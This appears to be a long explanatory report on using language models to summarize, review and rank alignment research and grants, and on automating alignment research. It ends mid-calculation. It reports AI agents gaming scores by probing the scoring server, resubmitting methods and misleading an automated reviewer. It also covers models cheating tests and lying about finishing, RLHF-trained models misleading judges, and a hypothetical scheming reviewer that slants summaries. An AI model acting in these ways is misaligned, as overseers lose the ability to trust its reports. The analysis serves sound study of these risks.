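# Using language models to summarize, review and prioritize alignment research: risks, evidence and quality controls

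## How language models are used to read, review and rank alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which funds such work, also lists among its aims avoiding harmful side effects and keeping systems under human control. Some researchers prove theorems about idealised agents. Others build tests to detect when a model is lying, or examine a model's internal computations for signs of what drives its behaviour.

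Researchers and funders now use language models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to search for alignment papers, summarize them and score grant proposals. If the models make mistakes or are biased towards some conclusions, they could change which alignment problems people work on.

People use language models for this work mainly because there is so much research to read. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual list of the field's output, included about 800 links, up from roughly 300 the year before and 200 in 2023. Part of that rise came from a more thorough search. Arb estimates that the field grows around 20% a year, and expects that compiling the list by hand will eventually stop making sense, even with a model's help. Funding is growing too. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, and had £27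 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. Language models also add to the amount of material that needs review. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted grant proposals exceeding the capacity of human reviewers, and AI companies plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research.

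### What people already use models for

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes the most ambitious documented search tool, built by a newcomer to the field. Claude first found about 350 papers by searching for AI safety papers and existing lists of them. The author then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. Claude summarized and tagged each paper and scored it for novelty and applicability, though the author advises against relying much on the scores. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. The author uses it to find work relevant to a new project, then has a model read and combine the best matches.

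Digests cover the newest papers. *The Guardrail*, a free website, takes papers daily from the preprint server arXiv. Gemini 3 Flash assesses each paper's relevance to AI safety, sorts it into categories and summarizes its abstract in one or two sentences. A weekly email ranks ten papers by significance and novelty. Over the eleven weeks ending with the last full week of March 2026, the site picked 110 of 9,716 papers for the email, or about 1.1%. The site's maker acknowledges that the relevance filter lets in some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones.

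*How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes how the sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that accept correction from people, used Claude to help screen proposals. The manager read more than 100 applications in the fund's first round and made private notes, then had Claude judge 93 of them separately using a written description of the manager's methods. When the two disagreed about whether an applicant was promising at all, the manager reviewed the application again. Some applicants submitted text that a model had clearly written, and the manager counted it against them.

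Nottingham (2025), in *Announcing Manival*, describes a more automated evaluator, which grew out of work on AI safety grants. Search models score an application on separate points, such as the leaders' expertise, and Claude combines the results into an overall evaluation. Nottingham expected it to help flag projects to look into, but did not want people to defer to it. One early user got a surprisingly low score for a familiar applicant. The tool had deducted points for missing information about the team, although it was there.

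Other uses are still plans. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the founders of a public funding platform imagine AI helping to decide which incoming applications get scarce attention first. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder that backs the Alignment Project, has a broader plan that is not specific to alignment. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, lists AI-assisted assessment among eight measures that UKRI announced in September, along with a promise to keep human judgement central.

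In the neighbouring field of cybersecurity, a UKRI-supported research network called CRANE used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a funding call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

### From search to safety assessment

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student posts a paper showing that a model can pass a popular honesty test and still mislead its users, then applies for a grant to build a better test.

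An engineer at an AI company who wants to know how far to trust an old test might ask a model for the relevant papers. The model selects them and returns a list that doesn't show what was excluded. In the Claude database, this screening step removed around 5,000 of the 8,000 candidates, most of them presumably for good reason.

If the student's paper is selected, the engineer receives a summary of it. The language model selects which claim to keep and may omit a warning that the result held for only two of the five models tested. A model may also review the paper and rate how serious its faults are, and an editor who reads only the review will not see a strength that the model missed. When a model ranks papers for a weekly top ten, a subscriber does not see the eleventh paper or how close it came to being included.

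The grant application goes through similar sorting, but more is at stake because the student may never build the test without the money. If a model screens the proposals first, the funder's staff never compare the shortlisted ones with those it removed.

Inside a company, the scarce resource may be computing power. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a late stage of automation in which AI agents propose research directions and people decide how to allocate resources, much as a funding body does. People would still make the choice, but only among directions that an agent had proposed.

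The final step is an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into an estimate of how likely an AI system is to be safe. Combining hundreds of papers is hard, so one might ask an agent to pick a few key ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this creates another difficulty, because the assessment then depends on the agent's judgment of which papers matter. If the agent leaves out the student's paper, the people deciding whether to release the new system will accept its honesty score without question.

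The amount of good work lost between search and funding depends on whether the mistakes at each step are related. Suppose that search, ranking and funding each wrongly drop one good piece of work in ten. If the mistakes are independent, about 27% of good work is lost (1 − 0.9³), spread across many topics. If all three steps use one model with one blind spot, they make correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to occur together because their sources share a model, method or assumption. The total loss could then be as low as 10%, but the same kind of work would be lost every time, and a second funder using the same model would drop it too.

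### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and LLM judges

Some of these decisions are much easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues, building on work by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

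Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks have no clear test of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easier to supervise. People are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Alignment has many hard-to-supervise tasks because researchers cannot measure what they care about. They cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study stand-ins such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then argue about how much the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among these tasks, because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Triage is therefore one of the harder fuzzy tasks to supervise.

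An LLM judge is a language model used to score or compare pieces of work. Fuzzy tasks have no answer key, so researchers usually compare the LLM judge with human judges. One common measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two judges prefer the same item in a pair. Choosing at random gives 50% agreement, so a rate of 60% is only 10 percentage points above chance.

When judges give verdicts such as "promising" and "not promising", the agreement expected by chance depends on how often each judge gives each verdict, and it can be high. Claude and the Corrigibility Research Fund's manager gave the same verdict, out of three possible ones, on 73% of applications. But the manager had marked about 75% as not promising and pointed out that giving every application that verdict would have produced more agreement. The published breakdown implies that Claude marked about 77% as not promising.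 If both had assigned verdicts at random, each at their own rates, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time. Claude could also see the manager's email replies to applicants, which in some cases revealed the manager's opinion.

Of every 100 applications, the manager initially rated about 25 as promising or better, and Claude dismissed 11 of those. After reading Claude's reasons, the manager accepted its judgment on nine of the 11. The exercise could not show whether Claude was right about those nine or just persuasive.

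A fair test also needs a human baseline, because experts often disagree with each other. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared six freely downloadable models with the original reviewers of 2,267 UK grant applications in engineering and the social sciences. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put applications in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 0.19 with individual reviewers, who averaged 0.24 with each other. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model and a reviewer would agree on which of two applications is better about 56% of the time, and two reviewers would agree about 58% of the time. The gap was much wider for members of the final funding panels, where the model's correlation with panellists was 0.14, compared with 0.38 among the panellists themselves. Gemma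 3 is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do, but this doesn't affect the finding that human reviewers had low agreement with each other.

### Three ways to steer a field

A language model that scores papers can make two kinds of error, and they affect a research field differently. We can write its score for a paper as *s* = *m* + *b* + *e*, where *m* is the paper's real merit, *b* is an error the model makes every time it reads a paper of that kind, and *e* is a random error that changes from one reading to the next.

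The term *e* is random error. Averaging *n* independent readings divides the typical random error by √*n*, so ten readings reduce an error of two points on a ten-point scale to about 0.6. Yusuf relied on this effect. The models' individual scores were inaccurate, but scores averaged over repeated readings produced rankings that matched the experts' to some degree. Across a whole field, random errors partly cancel even without repeated readings, because they favour no topic over another. When a model reads one student's proposal only once, no averaging reduces the error in that score.

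Systematic error is the *b*, and averaging does not reduce it. The Claude database grew by following citations from its first 350 papers, so it under-represents blog posts and anything else outside arXiv, and it leans towards the topics of those first papers. Much alignment work appears only on blogs and forums. Readers of the announcement soon noticed that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for work on how neural networks function. Running the same search ten times, or having a skilled model run it, would have left the same gap, because the gap came from the method a person chose.

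A preference pushes towards an outcome. For example, a model disposed to keep developers from adopting a certain kind of monitoring might find slightly more fault with proposals to improve that monitoring. In a table of scores, this would look like a systematic error. The difference would appear when someone tried to correct the scores. A fund that knows its judge marks theoretical work half a point too low can add the half point back. A model with a preference might respond to such a correction by writing less flattering summaries or leaving papers off the reading list. If it did this covertly and strategically, in pursuit of a hidden objective, it would be scheming.

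### Why a wrong ranking is hard to notice

Arb Research's review contained both wrong facts and wrong selections, which came to light in very different ways. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups covered, pointed out that the review listed three of the group's papers under plausible but invented titles, although the links worked. The review also listed an invented critique of the group's work, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. Anyone who clicked the links could have found these mistakes, and the people who wrote the papers were bound to notice them.

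The omissions took far more work to find. Arb's team had used a model to filter more than 3,000 links for relevance and found that it systematically left out relevant ones, so they went through the links by hand. But a model had already filtered the list they checked, though more cautiously, and anything it had wrongly removed stayed out unless someone happened to know of it.

When a funder rejects a project, the evidence needed to tell whether that was a mistake may never exist, because rejected projects usually produce no results. A funder who checks an LLM judge against the outcomes of funded projects will therefore learn about money wasted on bad projects but almost nothing about good projects the judge missed.

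Rejection can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe how a topic without datasets or preliminary results loses to one that has them, and so "stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before". They cite a 2018 study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose nearly identical review scores fell just above or just below a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that research achievements from the first grant explained the gap. Yet someone comparing the two groups' records afterwards might well conclude that the reviewers had chosen wisely. Even random review errors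 that are harmless on average can therefore make a lasting difference to applicants near the threshold.

Rereading rejected work is the surest way to find what was wrongly rejected, but funders seldom have a reason to do it. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE agreed in October to reassess every application in the call after academics objected to its use of AI.

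## The case for handing alignment research to AI systems

The main argument for automating alignment research is about speed. AI companies already use AI systems to help develop better ones. If this speeds up capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, while alignment research still moves at human speed, alignment will fall behind. Anthropic introduced an August 2026 study with the words "As AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes increasingly important".

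*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems speed up the work of building still better ones. In the safety loop, safe access to better AI systems improves people's ability to handle the next ones safely. In Carlsmith's worst scenarios, the capabilities loop takes off while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". If AI labour let capabilities researchers do ten years of work in one, alignment researchers working at human speed would have one year to prepare for systems they had expected a decade later. Hiring would not close that gap, because at Arb Research's estimate of 20% growth a year, the field takes almost four years to double.

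One alternative is to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith supports that too, but worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve. If the world manages only a short pause, its prospects depend heavily on whether AI systems can safely do alignment research.

Another, simpler argument is that alignment research has too few researchers, which holds even if progress in AI doesn't accelerate. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), "We have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." They propose giving well-specified problems to AI agents, which would give people more time for vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement more.

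### From a literature tool to an automated researcher

One of the earliest projects in this area was Elicit, an assistant that used language models to find papers, summarize them and answer questions about them. Ought, the nonprofit research lab that built it, wanted AI to become as useful for open-ended questions, including questions about AI policy and alignment, as for goals that are easy to measure. When it turned Elicit into a separate company, Ought (2023) wrote that the company would share its mission of using progress in machine learning to help people reach good answers.

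In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned enough and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. The term comes from the software industry, where it means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. Leike also thought that judging an alignment idea is often easier than inventing one, so people could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best.

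OpenAI adopted a version of this plan the following year. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it at very large scale. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work, to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests detected them. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. Their four-year deadline, which Leike discussed in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), would have fallen in mid-2027. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

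Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong study, moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but that fuzzy tasks and research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) may be a bottleneck.

### How people could check the work

Carlsmith takes up Leike's idea and requires the system to safely perform every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build this system. But even people who couldn't align a superintelligence directly might be able to build a research system that helps them do it. They could keep supervising the system, reviewing its work as it appeared and stepping in only when they found a problem.

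The case for handing alignment research to AI systems depends on people being able to tell good research from bad, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of doing so. In output-focused evaluation, people examine the work itself, for example by reading a string theory textbook and trying to follow its claims. In process-focused evaluation, they examine what produced the work, such as the reputations of the professors who wrote the textbook and the peer review it received. People usually combine the two, trusting a colleague's analysis partly because it looks right and partly because they know the colleague was trying to get it right. With an AI system, they may have much less evidence about the process, so they have to examine the output more closely.

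Process-focused evaluation means predicting how a model will behave on tasks that nobody can check. Suppose researchers can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not three. They can train a model on level one, see how well it does on level two, and treat the result as evidence about level three. Carlsmith warns that this fails if the model is scheming, because it could behave well only on the levels that people can check.

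A funder who uses a model to rank grant proposals can check the ranking in two ways. Experts can read the proposals and judge the ranking, but this gives up much of the time saved. The funder can also check how well the model ranked earlier proposals, but funders seldom learn what rejected projects would have achieved. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith notes that this complicates the goal of matching top experts, since one must ask "according to who?"

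Some types of alignment research are harder to evaluate than others. Work that aims to improve a single number, such as how often a model gives honest answers, is the easiest to check. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is more like ordinary experimental science, where people have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones even without such a number. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge, because neither experiments nor mathematical proof can settle much. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and to forecasting the distant future, and says people's record there is much weaker.

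Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first. AI systems could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate AI work, including how to detect scheming, and people could use the best methods to automate conceptual research. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve similar problems in biology or product design. But a company can usually repeat a failed training run, and it may not get a second chance if its argument that a powerful system is safe turns out to be flawed.

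### The weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic's study tested whether automation works on a problem with a numerical score: weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for the much smarter systems that people may have to supervise. Wen and colleagues used a teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with about 4 billion. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot answers was better.

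The measure of success was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The strong ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on the correct answers instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

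Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs). Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own isolated workspace, and the agents shared findings on a forum. A remote server scored their predictions. Within five days and 800 total agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the example above, the researchers' best student would answer 64.6% of questions correctly, and the agents' best student would answer 79.4% correctly.

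The difference is very large, but the comparison was uneven. The people were tuning old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Even if both people had worked twelve hours a day, they would have put in only 168 hours. The agents could also submit predictions to the server as often as they liked, so they were searching for whatever did well on that particular test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new data.

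They did so with two of the ideas, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

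A trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, found no clear benefit, since the half-point improvement was within the range of random variation. Anthropic's shorter account calls the method tested the agents' "most effective", but according to the paper it had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own judgments. On Anthropic's data those judgments were too weak a signal to correct much, and Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting them was too simple. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether the 0.97 method would help a commercial model, but it fits the paper's broader finding that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the models and data they had worked with.

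### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. For code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned to group programs by the model that wrote them, since some models made more mistakes.

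Agents also recovered correct answers from the scoring server. Each question had only two possible answers, so an agent could submit its predictions, change one, submit again and see which version scored higher. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. A submission limit stopped the gaming only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

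Anthropic reports that it caught and disqualified such entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. The task had correct answers, and the researchers had already put considerable effort into removing shortcuts from it.

### Why starting points mattered

The nine agents did best when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They made much less progress, although their best PGR was still almost three times the human baseline. The agents also did worse with too much guidance. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, they could no longer run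 a quick experiment before committing to an idea.

So people contributed something even to the highly automated version. They gave each agent a rough starting direction, which cost them almost nothing.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems, with ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, making things up, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

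The researchers scored every method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed. They then combined these shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed half the distance on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would score zero, rather than the 37.5% an ordinary average would give. An agent therefore could not do well by solving one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

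For each of the ten behaviours, the researchers held back a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers ran a separate check with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios and converses with another to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better for almost every behaviour and length of conversation. These results are stronger evidence than the single score in the weak-to-strong study, because the hidden tests differed from the ones the agents had worked on. The Petri check is only partly independent, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them. If Claude models share a blind spot about some kind of deception, the agents and the judge could both miss it.

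*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study, reports that the improvements also came with lower scores for following instructions in all ten trained models, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check on general ability because it could detect only larger drops.

Four more Claude agents had reviewed the literature before the experiments began. For each behaviour, the agents running the experiments mostly used the dominant approach in the published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the combined score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. They tried each condition only once, so the sizes of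 these effects are uncertain. Still, the review seems to have given the agents more than they could find themselves during the run, and an error in it could have affected all five of them.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours and got up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

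However, the human researchers could not test an idea and then improve it, and the agents' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

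In a second comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems of this kind. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, which seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study. The results may differ because the agents in the later study started with a shared literature review, so they depended less on a person for ideas.

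In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri test covering all ten behaviours. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. This test is closer to the case the speed argument is about, where a current model helps to align a better successor. But Sonnet 5 had been improving its score on that same kind of test, while Anthropic's full training had to cover much more than ten behaviours.

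Cheating was less common than the weak-to-strong results might suggest. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve each method. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories. The final check for cheating used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

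### From scored experiments to triage

These two studies make a good case for giving AI agents well-defined alignment experiments. The case for letting them decide which research matters is much weaker, because in both studies people had already made that decision. They had chosen the problem, weak-to-strong supervision in one study and the ten behaviours in the other, and built a way to score progress. Anthropic describes its problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" for this reason. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can already measure, citing Bowkis and colleagues' warning about work that is harder to supervise. Their agents would have no score to improve for a new kind of failure until someone noticed it and decided that it deserved a benchmark.

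A score also reduces the need for good judgement. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, and that works when each idea takes little time and money to test. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good. A team that can test 150 of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one good idea (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). A funder that can't test ideas first and picks five at random has about a 5% chance. The funder needs taste because each choice may take years and a large share of the budget to test, and even then people may disagree about whether the project succeeded.

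The finding that agents did equally well with and without human starting ideas has the same limitation. An agent could abandon its first idea as soon as the scores showed that something else worked better, so a poor starting point wasted only a few hours. A funder that picks the wrong research programme gets no such signal, so the finding is weak evidence about whether humans or agents would choose better when nobody can check the choice quickly.

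Some early work on the weak-to-strong study came closer to triage. Wen and colleagues had Claude produce a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, instead of letting the agents develop ideas as they went. The results were much worse. The ideas were concentrated in a few directions, such as self-training, and many that sounded principled did not work. More rounds of checking and debate helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. These were informal observations from development, and people also find it difficult to choose ideas in advance. The observations are still the most relevant evidence in either study, because a funder reading proposals also has to choose before seeing results.

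In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues used an LLM judge as a filter, letting agents pursue only methods that the judge considered novel enough. With the filter, the agents produced more novel methods, according to the judge's own scores. In the Petri conversations, the novel method was much better than the usual one at reducing power-seeking, but worse at reducing sycophancy.

Supporters of automation reply that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help people train models on the fuzzy tasks themselves, such as planning research projects, which is Anthropic's example. That would require a method that works well outside the setting where agents found it, and the results on code and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that this will take more work. Chen and colleagues propose a more limited step: training models to predict whether an experiment will succeed before anyone runs it. People could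 check those predictions against the results. However, a model could become very good at predicting which experiments will work and still be unable to judge which are worth running. Anthropic has also built a test called TASTE, which compares models' choices between research proposals with those of experienced researchers.

For now, both research teams want people to keep making the less well-defined decisions. Wen and colleagues hope that automation will give people more time for them, and Chen and colleagues imagine people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining the best ones. But the agents also create more work for those people. In the study of ten behaviours, the agents wrote a short paper for each of their 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues say that this was far more than a person could check by rerunning the experiments, so someone still has to decide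 which papers to read.

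## The case that honest mistakes would mislead the field

An AI agent with no hidden objective could still produce research that misleads the people who rely on it. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that a company could then deploy a misaligned system in the belief that it was safe. They deliberately leave out scheming. They also leave out cases where researchers look for a way to align a system and find none, because people would at least know that they had failed.

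They imagine a company developing a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Each agent helps people study its successor, and the work ends in an overall safety assessment, which here estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next agent. One bad assessment could therefore spoil all the later ones. The argument runs as follows:

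1. The assessment must show low risk, and it must also be calibrated. Of the systems that such assessments rate as 1% likely to be scheming, about 1% should really be scheming.
2. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers have to judge what stand-ins such as honesty tests reveal about a powerful system, and combine many results whose uncertainties are related.
3. Human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed, so the research will contain errors that nobody notices. This is true whether people do the work or train agents to do it.
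4. Errors in AI-generated research will probably be harder to notice than errors in human research.
5. Most sciences eventually discover such errors when a later experiment or a real-world system fails. In alignment, that failure could be a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time. Training them on human approval can't teach this, because the human judges have the flaws that cause the problem. One alternative is to train agents on easier tasks and trust the skill to carry over, but nobody can directly measure how well it carries over to work nobody can check. The other is scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they couldn't reliably check unaided. Existing methods split a hard question into easier ones but lack a good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and related.

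### Errors inside a single study

An agent might run an honesty test correctly on a small model, report the right numbers, and wrongly conclude that a much more capable model will be honest too. Bowkis and colleagues call this an output-level failure, because the fault lies in one piece of research.

People who make this case point to errors that models already make, such as convincing but false proofs and exaggerated accounts of unfinished work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing them in 29% of samples, according to the companies' own reports from April 2026. People could easily catch this behaviour because they knew that no honest solution existed, but they don't know what an honest answer to an open research question would look like.

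A flawed measure does more damage than a flawed result. Human researchers designed the PGR score that Anthropic's agents worked to raise. If agents start designing such scores themselves, a hidden fault in one will affect every study that uses it as a target.

### Why reviewers might miss AI errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people would rate highly. It therefore rewards work that looks right to the judges and removes only the errors they notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program.

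RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy but made them much more convincing. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tended to run. A detector that spotted deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on these unplanned ones. The models were small and the judges were in a hurry, so the effect on experts reviewing alignment papers could be much smaller, though reviewers with many AI-written papers to read would be in a hurry too.

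Reviewers may miss other errors because no human researcher would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Renaming the file takes seconds, but a reviewer has to think to check the name. They also point out that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from signs that no reviewer would think to look for.

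Agents may also repeat each other's mistakes, because they share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. If two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated because neither could predict the outcomes. The human figure also comes from separate research.

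Another measure avoids this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement of this kind across hundreds of models, with more agreement between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Getting a second opinion from a different company's model therefore helps less than one might hope, and may help even less as models improve.

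The volume of AI research makes such links harder to find. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a weakness, while the 1,601 short papers that Claude agents wrote in the study of ten alignment failures form about 1.3 million. Checking every pair would still not be enough, because a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

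The last reason is a prediction about much more capable systems. Methods for aligning a superintelligence may depend on concepts that people cannot understand, or on patterns that an agent has learned from more data than anyone could read. Careful reading would not help in that case, and the only option left would be what Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation of the agent itself.

### Ten studies with a shared assumption

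People can also draw wrong conclusions from combining studies that are each correct within their stated limits. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure. They imagine ten papers that all find evidence against scheming and all rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a safe model passes each study with probability 0.8 and an unsafe model with probability 0.4. Each pass is then twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply:

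(0.8 / 0.4)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

Ten passes therefore favour safety by 1,024 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption with a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies can't tell the two kinds of model apart, and any model passes each one with probability 0.8. For a safe model, nothing changes:

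P(ten passes, if safe) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1074

An unsafe model can now pass all ten in two ways. It can be lucky ten times while the assumption is true, or it can pass because the assumption is false:

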